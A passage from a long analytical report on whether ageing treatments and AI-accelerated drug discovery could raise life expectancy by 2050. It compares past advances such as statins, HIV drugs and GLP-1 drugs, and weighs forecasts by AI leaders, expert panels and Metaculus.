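4. But researchers have had 20 years to improve the therapies, and the new versions remove enough of the difficult damage to make these people biologically 40 again.

The argument's main strength is that it requires only that each generation of therapies keep people alive until the next, not a perfect cure. Phoenix and de Grey (2007) simulated this process in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* and concluded that a plausible rate of progress would be enough once the therapies reached a certain threshold. According to the book, the damage that doctors cannot repair would have to halve about every 40 years at first, and more slowly later.

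The forty years start only after the first therapies have given people 20 or 30 extra years, so the condition is more demanding than it sounds. The simulation assumes both that first success and the later rate of improvement. It reproduces the ages at which people die today, but so do Alon's model and the Gompertz formula, which has only two parameters. The match is therefore weak evidence that the simulation correctly predicts the effects of therapies nobody has made.

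The 60-year-old in the worked example shows how much depends on timing and on repeat treatments working:

| Treatment from age 60 | Average years left |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| One ten-year reversal | 32 |
| Every 10 years, each reversal half as large as the last | 39 |
| A ten-year reversal every 20 years | 43 |
| A ten-year reversal every 10 years | 227 |

Only the last schedule lets the person escape ageing. If the treatments come half as often, or each is half as strong as the one before, the person gains 16 to 20 years. That would be an enormous medical success, but far short of a life without ageing.

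Some evidence suggests that repeat treatments could weaken. In parabiosis experiments, scientists join the bloodstreams of an old and a young mouse, which makes some of the old mouse's tissues look younger. Researchers quoted in *Replacement‐Based Ageing Interventions for Systemic Rejuvenation* say the effects fade over time, and one laboratory is now testing whether longer or repeated joining would help. The treatments would also have to work in people who are already old. In mice that started treatment late in life, the best results added 6–14% to total lifespan, far less than the 20 or 30 years that de Grey's first step requires in people.

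De Grey uses the history of flight to support the idea of steady improvement. Engineers failed for centuries, but Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic only 24 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The first jet airliner followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and has had no faster successor, which makes the comparison less encouraging. Rapid improvement is common after a breakthrough, but cost or safety can stop it, and escape velocity requires it to continue for as long as the patients live.

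Most of this dispute makes no difference to a forecast of period life expectancy in 2050. Suppose the first rejuvenation therapy reached patients in 2035, which is very early for a treatment of the whole body, and gave them 20 extra years. They would need the next therapies around 2055, so death rates in 2050 would reflect only the first.

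## How quickly earlier medical advances lowered death rates

Better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought the largest late-life gain on record, but that gain took about forty years. HIV drugs cut American deaths from HIV by about 70% in three years, but under conditions that would not apply to a treatment for ageing. The new obesity drugs are spreading faster than statins did, but an optimistic projection is that they will lower American deaths by only about 6% by 2045.

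| | Statins | HIV drug combinations | Semaglutide (obesity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1973 | About 1990 | About 2012 |
| First US approval | 1987 | 1995–1996 | 2017 for diabetes, 2021 for obesity |
| Wide use | 25% of over-45s by 2005–2008 | Most diagnosed patients by 1997 | About 12% of adults on this type of drug in late 2025 |
| Fewer deaths in a large trial | 13% | About half | 19% |
| Effect on all US deaths | Perhaps 4–6% | 1.3% | 2–6% projected by 2045 |

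### Heart disease

In 1970, heart disease caused 41% of American deaths. *Heart Disease Mortality in the United States, 1970 to 2022* (King, Yuthok and colleagues, 2025) found that the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease then fell by 66%, or about 2% a year. The rate for heart attacks alone fell by 89%. *As fewer Americans die from heart attacks* (Bai, 2025) reports that about 60% of people over 65 who reached hospital with a heart attack in 1970 left alive, compared with over 90% now.

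This had several causes. Coronary care units and bypass surgery spread from the 1960s, and angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery from inside, arrived in 1977. Clot-dissolving drugs, stents and statins followed in the 1980s and 1990s. The share of adults who smoked also fell, from about 40% in 1970 to 14% in 2019.

Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, estimated how much treatments and changes in risk factors had each contributed to the decrease. If the death rates of 1980 had persisted, 341,745 more Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of coronary disease in 2000. The researchers estimated each treatment's contribution by multiplying four numbers. For example, about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 went to hospital with a heart attack in 2000, 84% of them received aspirin, aspirin lowers the risk of death by 15%,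 and about 5.4% of such men die within a year, so aspirin prevented about 696 deaths in that group. For smoking, blood pressure and other risk factors, they combined the change since 1980 with its known effect on coronary deaths.

| Contribution | Share of the fall in coronary deaths |
|---|---|
| Drugs and other non-surgical care | About 40% |
| Bypass surgery and angioplasty | About 7% |
| Lower cholesterol in people not on statins | 24% |
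| Lower blood pressure in people not on drugs for it | 20% |
| Less smoking | 12% |
| More exercise | 5% |
| Higher body weight | −8% |
| More diabetes | −10% |
| Unexplained | About 9% |

These shares are rough. Treatments prevented an estimated 58,000 deaths if every assumption is set at its least favourable, and 347,000, more than the whole fall, if every assumption is set at its most favourable. In similar studies, treatments accounted for 38% of the fall in England and Wales and only 23% in Finland.

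The split also depends on what researchers count. *Why choice of metric matters* compares results from four countries and finds that risk factors account for a much larger share of the benefit when it is measured in years of life gained instead of deaths prevented. Years of life gained is the relevant measure for life expectancy, so the best precedent for a large late-life gain came at least as much from changes in habits and diet as from new medicine.

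Some of the people saved soon died of something else. King and colleagues found that death rates from other heart conditions, such as heart failure, rose by 81% between 1970 and 2022, partly because more people were surviving with damaged hearts and partly because doctors changed how they fill in death certificates. Social Security Administration figures show the same problem across all causes of death. Between 1979 and 2024, cardiovascular death rates among men aged 65 to 84 fell by 2.5% a year, but their total death rate fell by only 1.3% a year. For women the figures were 2.4% and 0.75%.

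Iceland did better. *Analysing the Large Decline in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality* reports that coronary death rates there fell by 80% between 1981 and 2006, which accounted for 69% of the reduction in all deaths. The total death rate of men aged 25 to 74 fell by 47%, or about 2.5% a year. No country has lowered its total death rate much faster by reducing deaths from the leading cause, and this figure excludes people over 75, among whom most deaths now occur.

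In the United States, the death rate at 65 and over fell by 39% between 1968 and 2009, which is like giving older people the death rates of people five or six years younger. Even during the fastest decline, from 1968 to 1982, the rate fell by only 1.86% a year.

### Statins from discovery to common use

A team led by the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo found the first statin, mevastatin, in 1973 after screening thousands of moulds. In 1978 it lowered patients' cholesterol by 20–40% in a Japanese trial, according to *Akira Endo*, a history of the discovery. But worries about tumours ended its development, as *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports. Endo and the American company Merck had each found a closely related drug, lovastatin, which the FDA approved in 1987.

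At that point doctors had a drug that lowered cholesterol, but no proof that it saved lives. The proof came in 1994, when a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients found 30% fewer deaths on simvastatin over about five years. A later British trial of 20,536 people at high risk found 13% fewer. *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality* attributes that reduction to fewer deaths from heart and artery disease, with no increase in deaths from other causes.

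The share of Americans aged 45 and over taking a statin rose from 2% in 1988–1994 to 25% in 2005–2008, according to CDC's *Statistics on Statin Use*. The Los Angeles Times' *Statins’ expanding reach falls short among women, minorities* (2016) reports that by 2013 almost 40 million people over 40 took one, or 28% of that age group. Cheap generic versions kept national spending on statins at about $17 billion a year while the number of users rose by 80%. Women, ethnic minorities and the uninsured were still less likely to get the drugs.

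Statin use among people without heart disease has been flat since 2013–2014 (Gotkine, 2023, *Statin Use Increased From 1999-2000 to 2013-2014, Then Plateaued*). Statins are cheap and have strong trial evidence, but they took forty years to go from the laboratory to this level of use, and most middle-aged people still don't take them.

As a rough estimate, if 28% of people took statins and each had 13% less risk of death, national deaths would be about 4% lower. Older people use them more. In *Prescription Cholesterol-lowering Medication Use in Adults Aged 40 and Over*, Gu, Paulose-Ram and colleagues (2014) found that 48% of those aged 75 and over took a cholesterol drug. At that rate of use, the reduction would be about 6%, or about 0.2% a year over the 26 years from 1987 to 2013. This may be too high, because many users are healthier than the trial's patients, and many stop taking the drug.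 Ford and colleagues assumed that only half of patients without symptoms took enough of their medicine for it to work.

### HIV drugs after 1996

AIDS was the leading cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44 in 1995. Doctors had used AZT since 1987, but HIV soon became resistant to it. Between December 1995 and March 1996, the FDA approved the first three protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to mature. Taken with two older drugs, one of these could suppress the virus for years.

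In a trial of 1,156 patients with HIV, 1.4% of those on three drugs died, compared with 3.1% of those on two, and the organisers stopped the trial early. HIV deaths in the United States fell almost at once, from about 43,100 in 1995 to 31,100 in 1996, 16,500 in 1997 and 13,400 in 1998.

AIDS deaths fell quickly largely because the patients were so ill. At nine American clinics, the death rate among severely ill patients fell from 29 per 100 a year in early 1995 to 9 by mid-1997. When so many patients would otherwise die within a year or two, an effective drug lowers the national death rate within months. Most of these patients already had a diagnosis and a doctor, and public programmes paid for many who could not afford treatment. Regulators also had a good surrogate endpoint, the amount of virus in the blood, so the FDA could approve one of the drugs after a 42-day review.

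A treatment for ageing would have few of these advantages. A typical 70-year-old is very unlikely to die within a year and may feel well. Ageing has no equivalent of the virus count, and there are far more possible patients.

HIV caused less than 2% of American deaths at its peak, so the 70% fall in HIV deaths removed only about 1.3% of all deaths. Because the victims were young, the fall probably added three or four months to life expectancy, a large gain for a disease that caused so small a share of deaths.

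People in poor countries waited much longer for these drugs. The combinations cost over $10,000 a year per patient until 2001, when generic manufacturers began selling them for a few hundred dollars, and worldwide AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004. Unlike a forecaster for the United States, a forecaster for southern Africa in 1996 needed to know what the drugs would cost as well as whether they worked.

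### GLP-1 obesity drugs

GLP-1 is a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. The first diabetes drug that copies it reached American patients in 2005, but weight loss was modest until semaglutide and tirzepatide. In a trial comparing the two, people lost an average of 15 kg on semaglutide and 23 kg on tirzepatide over 72 weeks.

The best evidence on deaths comes from SELECT, a trial funded by semaglutide's maker, Novo Nordisk. It gave semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 overweight people aged 45 or over who had heart or artery disease but not diabetes. Over an average of 40 months, 4.3% of those on the drug died, compared with 5.2% on placebo, a 19% lower risk. By the Gompertz law, this is like being two years younger. The result is less certain than the trial's main finding of fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. The fall in cardiovascular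 deaths alone narrowly missed statistical significance, so the trial's rules did not allow a formal test of total deaths. The trial also provides little evidence about overweight people with healthy hearts, who have less to gain.

Americans have taken up GLP-1 drugs quickly. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF in late 2025, about one in eight American adults were taking one, including people who took it for diabetes. Statins took more than a decade after approval to become that common among people over 40. But in records covering about 125,000 Americans, nearly two-thirds of GLP-1 users without diabetes stopped within a year, and people who stop usually regain most of the weight they lost.

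Swiss Re's *The future of metabolic health and weight loss drugs* projects these reductions in cumulative deaths from all causes by 2045:

| Scenario | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Baseline | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Optimistic | 6.4% | 5.1% |

The baseline assumes that most overweight and obese people will use the drugs, far more than do now, and that some will change their habits permanently. The optimistic figure is about what we would expect if a third of those at risk of dying took a drug as effective as semaglutide was in the SELECT trial.

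Swiss Re is a reinsurer, and longer lives reduce its life insurance claims but raise its pension costs, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate. It does, however, use the research to promote its services to insurers. Researchers led from Yale University estimated in 2024 that wider access to the drugs could prevent about 42,000 American deaths a year, or 1.4% of the total. They have no drug to sell, but they were arguing for wider access, and a high estimate helps that argument.

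If GLP-1 drugs made death rates 4% lower in 2045, American life expectancy would be about five months higher. The drugs would lower death rates by 0.2% a year, which is similar to the effect of statins and less than a fifth of the 1.1% annual improvement that the ONS already assumes for Britain. Swiss Re's *The future of life expectancy* forecasts only a small benefit from weight-loss treatments on their current path and a larger one from better cancer diagnosis and treatment. GLP-1 drugs look like part of the long-term decline in death rates, so a forecaster who added their effect to that trend would probably count it twice.

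### Obesity and overdoses

Some of the benefit of new treatments can also go to offsetting new harms. Obesity among American adults rose from 15% in the 1970s to about 40%, and Swiss Re cites a forecast of more than 55% by 2050 if nothing changes. In Ford and colleagues' model, higher body weight and more diabetes caused about 59,000 extra coronary deaths in 2000. Without those deaths, the fall in coronary deaths since 1980 would have been about a sixth larger. Part of the benefit of GLP-1 drugs will come from reversing this harm.

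Overdoses raised death rates mainly at younger ages. Between 2009 and 2024, death rates kept falling slowly among Americans over 65 but rose by 0.47% a year among those aged 15 to 49. Bonnet and colleagues cite research attributing the stagnation of American life expectancy in the 2010s to drug deaths and stalled progress against heart disease. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent almost none of the overdose deaths, and each death at 35 takes away more than forty years of life. National life expectancy could therefore fall short of expectations even if the drug worked.

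### How fast an ageing treatment would have to spread

The next table shows how much a treatment for ageing that reached the market in 2035 would lower adult death rates by 2050, assuming a Gompertz slope of 0.1. At the slow speed, the share of adults using it rises steadily to 18% over the fifteen years, roughly as statin use did among Americans over 40. At the fast speed, three-quarters of adults start within three years, which is closer to the uptake of treatment among HIV patients after 1996.

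| Uptake | Ageing slows by 20% | People become ten years younger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, like statins | 2% lower (0.2% a year) | 11% lower (0.8% a year) |
| Fast, like HIV drugs | 18% lower (1.3% a year) | 47% lower (4.2% a year) |

These falls would come on top of ordinary progress, which the US Trustees put at about 0.7% a year for older people. A drug that slowed ageing and spread like HIV drugs would bring the total fall to about 2% a year, slightly faster than in the best American period since 1968. If it spread like statins, its effect would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between decades. Only the fast reversal exceeds the 3% a year that radical life extension requires. The figures in the slow row are somewhat too low, because older people would probably take up the treatment more readily than the young, but even doubling them would make little difference to these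 comparisons.

How quickly people would adopt a drug against ageing depends partly on whether they notice the benefit. Someone taking semaglutide can see that they have lost weight, while someone taking a statin feels no different. A drug that slowed ageing by a fifth would be like a statin in this respect. People would notice a reversal of ageing more easily, and it would be much easier to sell.

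A reprogramming treatment might also be much harder to pay for. The first gene therapy for inherited blindness went on sale in the United States at $850,000 for both eyes. At that price, treating every American over 60 would cost more than twice the country's yearly economic output. Prices would have to fall roughly a hundredfold before a reprogramming treatment could spread the way pills do.

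## Whether AI will bring ageing treatments sooner

AI is already shortening the search for new drugs, but a treatment for ageing would still have to pass human trials and reach millions of patients before national death rates changed. If AI found such a treatment tomorrow, and trials and uptake took as long as they do now, life expectancy at 60 would be between one month and five and a half years higher by 2050, depending mostly on what the treatment did and how quickly people took it up.

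### What Amodei, Hassabis and Kurzweil predict

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and used to work in biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that "powerful AI" will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, he argues that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he said at Davos in January 2025 that the doubling could take as little as five to ten years.

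Amodei's recent statements are mostly about disease. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports his September prediction that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called that timeline impossible.

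Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Taken literally, the end of disease would mean that hardly anyone died except by accident or violence, because doctors attribute nearly all deaths after 60 to some disease.

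Ray Kurzweil told an audience at MIT in October 2025 to expect longevity escape velocity by roughly 2032, according to MIT News. Ynetnews reports that in 2026 he still held to that date. He argues that once computers can screen millions of possible treatments and simulate their effects, medicine should improve as fast as computing does.

Kurzweil also says that scientific progress already adds about four months to people's life expectancy for each year they live. That would be 0.33 years per year, above Olshansky's threshold for radical life extension. Most of the longest-lived populations gained less than 0.2 years per year in the 2010s, so Kurzweil's starting figure is too high. Olshansky called longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography" in comments to Popular Mechanics in November 2026.

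### The steps in Amodei's argument

Amodei gives the most detailed reasoning of the three. It has six steps:

1. Powerful AI works as a "virtual biologist". It chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, as well as analysing data.
2. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
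3. With far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came late: biologists had known CRISPR as part of bacteria's immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once. Experiments still take time and need repeating, so a century of progress might take ten years but not one.
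5. Trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect could get through in about a year. Regulators cleared the first Covid vaccines after about nine months.
6. Scientists would have roughly doubled human lifespan this century without AI, so AI brings that doubling forward.

The prediction about curing diseases depends mostly on the third step, the tenfold rise in discoveries. The prediction about lifespan also depends on the sixth step, which is the weakest. Compressing a century of progress into a decade gives people only the gains that century would have brought. The ONS expects ordinary progress to add 5.0 years to British women's life expectancy and 5.6 to men's in the fifty years to 2074. Twice that gain would be ten or eleven years, far short of seventy-five. Even so, life expectancy would rise at about escape velocity for that decade, so a forecaster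 who accepted only this weaker version of the argument would still have to discard the official projections.

The twentieth-century trend can't make up the missing years, because much of that doubling came from saving children, and rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. For 60-year-olds in the earlier Gompertz example to live to 150 on average, they would have to age about 94% more slowly from then on. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing diseases, but he trusts the trend anyway because, he argues, any smooth trend is the sum of very different advances. Vaupel similarly defended the straight line of record life expectancy, and the record is now almost four years below that line.

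Amodei also cites evidence from animals. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he writes that some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by as much as 50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. The best single drug in the American mouse-testing programme has produced about half that percentage increase. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but they evolved to do so over millions of years, and nobody knows how to give a person the same biology with a drug.

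### AI results in 2026

The best evidence that AI can make major discoveries comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These results make it much harder to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But a computer can check a proof quickly, and nobody can check a treatment for ageing that way. OpenAI had a machine-checked version of the smoothing proof one day after finding it.

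AI has also made progress in biology. Mion reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it works, it would be the kind of tool Amodei's argument depends on. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported new proteins designed to stick to five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs did so in laboratory tests. Sticking to a target is an early requirement for many drugs, but most molecules that meet it never become medicines.

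The result closest to ageing concerns partial reprogramming. The genes that reset a cell do so by making proteins, and the natural versions work badly: usually fewer than 0.1% of cells convert, and it can take three weeks. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, used an AI model trained largely on protein sequences to redesign two of the four proteins. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports these results:

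| | Redesigned SOX2 | Redesigned KLF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the natural protein | 317 amino acids | 513 amino acids |
| AI designs that beat the comparison | Over 30% | Nearly 50% |
| Earlier methods | Usually below 10% | 1 of 19 |

Together, the best designs raised markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. Within a week, more than 30% of cells from three donors over 50 showed such markers. After the scientists damaged human skin cells with a cancer drug, cells given the designed proteins had fewer DNA breaks than those given the natural proteins.

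This was fast and useful work, but the fiftyfold figure measures how readily cells turn into stem cells, a change that a treatment inside the body has to avoid. Proteins that push cells further in that direction might make tumours more likely, so doctors would need to control the dose even more carefully. The DNA-repair result matters more for ageing but is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.04 for one design compared with the natural proteins. All the experiments used cells in dishes. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, is an investor in Retro.

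Drug companies report smaller but more practical gains. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, collects several:

- Novartis now takes 18 to 24 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, down from three years.
- Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule, at eight weeks each. It now needs three rounds of four weeks, or 12 weeks instead of 64.
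- Sanofi saved at least a year on an asthma drug because AI helped it skip a study to find the right dose.

The Sanofi case is the most interesting for a forecaster, because it shortened human testing. The others save time before a trial begins.

So far, faster drug design has not led to many more clinical trials. In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a doctor who helped compile the count, expects the number to rise sharply within three years but told Reuters he did not think the drugs would win approval any quicker. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring that lowered readings on several ageing clocks. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20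 ml. That is promising for a lung disease, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug affects survival.

Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is a useful test of his timetable. In February 2026 he said simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", and Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to start human trials by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, its first drugs were still heading towards trials.

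### Why faster discovery may not mean faster cures

Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, estimates that AI can save up to two of the roughly four years that early discovery takes on average (赵, 2026, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*). He expects AI to cut the whole drug development process from 12 years to 8 within ten years, and hopes that by then 12% of drugs entering human trials will succeed, up from 8%.

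The higher success rate could matter as much as the time saved. If ten ageing drugs entered trials and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one approval would rise from 57% to 72%. But most ageing drugs depend on mouse results carrying over to people. If they don't, nearly all of the drugs would fail, even if AI designed a hundred more.

Narasimhan's main objection is that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. The figure is a guess, but the lack of knowledge is a real obstacle. Language models learned from vast amounts of text, and in mathematics they can test their own answers. Researchers studying how a living heart or brain ages have scans, blood samples and tissue from operations or autopsies, but they can hardly ever watch the same cells change over twenty years. Amodei accepts that biology lacks clean data, but argues that AI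 will invent better ways to collect it. That is plausible, but researchers can't use new instruments to observe the past twenty years of anyone's life.

Bringing a working drug to market takes factories and regulatory and sales staff. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article reporting that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and that no technology company has yet built a successful drug business. The second point is weaker than it looks, because an AI company can sell or license its discoveries to Pfizer or Novartis, which already have the factories and sales staff.

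### Ways to shorten the trials

Amodei's claim that large effects make for short trials is true of some ageing treatments but far from true of others. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, a one-year trial with about 4,500 people could detect the difference. If it gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 70-year-olds, about 1,100 people would be enough. Stifel (2025), an investment bank, also suggests testing ageing drugs in older patients, and thinks a trial measuring deaths could cost less than $100 million if the drug worked.

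A drug that slowed ageing by a fifth would prevent only about 1% of deaths in its first year. A trial would need about 17 million 70-year-olds to detect that effect in one year. Better AI wouldn't reduce that number unless it found a stronger treatment. The Covid vaccines were quick to test because they prevented about 95% of cases of an illness that people were catching every week.

Even for a strong treatment, a year may be too short to find the harms. Reprogramming might cause tumours that take years to appear, and regulators are likely to be cautious about a treatment for millions of people who feel well. Olshansky argues that we can confirm a treatment adds 20 years of life only after people have lived those years, which takes decades. He is right about that, but death rates would start to fall long before then. Amodei says in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan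 within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without yet knowing it.

Better surrogate endpoints would help most with drugs that only slow ageing. Amodei hopes that AI will find reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can test and improve ideas without waiting decades. AI could build better ageing clocks from existing records. But those records include almost nobody who has taken an effective ageing drug, so a new clock would still need a successful trial to validate it.

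Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones, but someone would still have to check the simulation against people who took the drug. Narasimhan agrees that regulators might ask for less human testing if researchers could show that they reliably predict a drug's effects, but he thinks animal and human tests will be unavoidable over the next decade. Simulation will probably replace some smaller studies first, much as Sanofi skipped its dose study.

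Researchers can also run trials side by side, with several treatments sharing one placebo group. This lets them test one drug without waiting for another to fail, though each trial still takes as long.

### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. Medicine fits this view well. Akira Endo's team found the first statin after about two years of searching, but statins took about forty more years to reach their present level of use. Even if AI had found the molecule immediately, it would have shortened this process by only about two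 years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a sharp reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than past technologies did, and that the earlier essay is popular partly because people would like it to be true. Amodei gives the best reason to expect such changes in medicine. He writes that slow experiments and institutions will hold AI back at first, but that over time it will find ways around them. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help countries set up trial systems with less bureaucracy. He adds that medicines, unlike many inventions, generally reach patients once they exist.

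Much of the delay in trials is organisational. The senolytic bone trial, for example, took four years to report on 20 weeks of treatment. AI could help find volunteers, handle the paperwork and analyse the data. Governments showed during the pandemic that they could remove obstacles to a medicine they urgently wanted, and millions of voters would want quick access to a drug that made old people visibly younger.

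Evidence from 2026 favours the argument made by Kapoor and his co-authors. Some companies halved the time they spend on early research, but the number of AI-enabled drugs in trials rose by only a tenth in eight months. This is weak evidence about 2035, because a drug that AI designed this year would hardly have reached patients yet. Their argument is also strongest for a drug with modest benefits, which gives regulators and patients little reason to hurry.

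### If discovery took no time

The earlier estimate that a new ageing drug could win approval in about 2041 already assumes that the drug is ready for human trials in January 2028. Instant discovery would make it more likely that a drug worth testing exists by then, but it would not bring the estimated approval date forward.

The next table shows how much the treatment would raise period life expectancy at 60 in 2050 if it were approved in early 2041, and if AI also cut the time from first human test to approval to four years, bringing approval forward to early 2032. It uses the same Gompertz example and two speeds of uptake as before.

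| Treatment and uptake | Approved in 2041 | Approved in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing slows by 20%, spreads like statins | 1 month | 4 months |
| Ageing slows by 20%, spreads like HIV drugs | 11 months | 2 years |
| People become ten years younger, spreads like statins | 7 months | 15 months |
| People become ten years younger, spreads like HIV drugs | 5.6 years | 5.6 years |

Finishing trials nine years sooner adds at most about a year to the 2050 figure. It adds nothing in the last row, because a reversal that spread so quickly would reach everyone who wanted it by 2044 with or without faster trials. A forecast to 2050 therefore depends more on whether AI finds a treatment that reverses ageing, and whether people can get it quickly, than on whether AI shortens testing by a few years.

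If a treatment that reversed ageing were approved in 2041 and spread like HIV drugs, it would add a full year to life expectancy at 60 by about 2042. If it spread like statins, that would take until about 2056. A drug that slowed ageing by a fifth and spread like statins would not add a year until about 2075, even if its use kept growing instead of levelling off as statin use did.

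## What ageing researchers, actuaries and forecasters expect

In mid-2026 a panel of AI experts forecast an American life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if AI advances rapidly, and 85 if it advances slowly. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expect far more, predicting that some country will reach longevity escape velocity in about 2054. Doctors and pension professionals expect life expectancy to roughly follow its past trend. There have been no treatments for ageing so far, so none of these groups has a track record of predicting them.

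### The 2026 panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has regularly surveyed one panel about AI since 2025. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's summary of the tenth survey, covers answers collected between 16 June and 7 July 2026. Panellists forecast American period life expectancy for several future years, assuming different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert (half the experts gave higher figures and half lower) answered as follows for 2100:

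| AI progress by 2030 | Life expectancy in 2100 | Gain since 2024 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 85 | 6 years | 0.08 |
| Rapid | 95 | 16 years | 0.21 |

The "10-year jump in life expectancy" in the summary is the difference between the two scenarios in 2100, and it applies only if AI progress is rapid. It is still a large difference. In 1950, American life expectancy was 65.6 for men and 71.1 for women, according to the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024), so the country has taken about three-quarters of a century to gain ten years.

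The slow figure is what the Social Security Trustees' projection would give if its pace up to 2056 continued to 2100. The rapid figure is well above any official projection but below the life expectancy of about 102 that the United States would reach by 2100 with radical life extension. Under the Gompertz law, death rates would have to fall by about 1.9% a year for life expectancy to reach 95. Older Americans' death rates have fallen that fast before, but never for more than about 15 years at a time. An 80-year-old in 2100 would have roughly the same risk of death as a 64-year-old has now, which would be a great achievement but far from a cure for ageing.

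The rapid scenario also assumes very fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel in 2025, describes AI that by 2030 does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts were told to assume new cancer cures within four years, and their median forecast for the end of the century was still 95. Many wrote that the gains would go disproportionately to the rich. Others pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer, as evidence that Americans could gain years just by catching up.

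The summary gives only conditional life expectancy forecasts, but the scenario probabilities allow a rough overall estimate. In the launch post, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If life expectancy in the moderate scenario were 90, halfway between the other two, the weighted average would be just under 90. The Census Bureau's projection would reach about the same level if life expectancy kept rising at the pace projected up to 2056.

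This sum is only a rough indication, because the institute later corrected its description of what the 23% and 28% measure, and because averaging medians is not the same as asking people for one overall forecast. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*," also objects that respondents had to choose among just three scenarios, all set at the end of 2030.

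The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They are well placed to judge how fast AI will improve, but most have no special knowledge of how a drug might slow ageing or how long its trials would take.

### What Metaculus users expect

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers and scores people once the outcome is known. Four of its questions are about much longer lives: *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity?* (2021); a 2020 question on whether some treatment for healthy people will add 25 years or more to the average lifespan by the start of 2067; *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*; and *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly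 AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The last question uses "radical life extension" more loosely than Olshansky does.

| Outcome | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape velocity in some country | September 2052 (139 forecasters) | May 2054 (142) |
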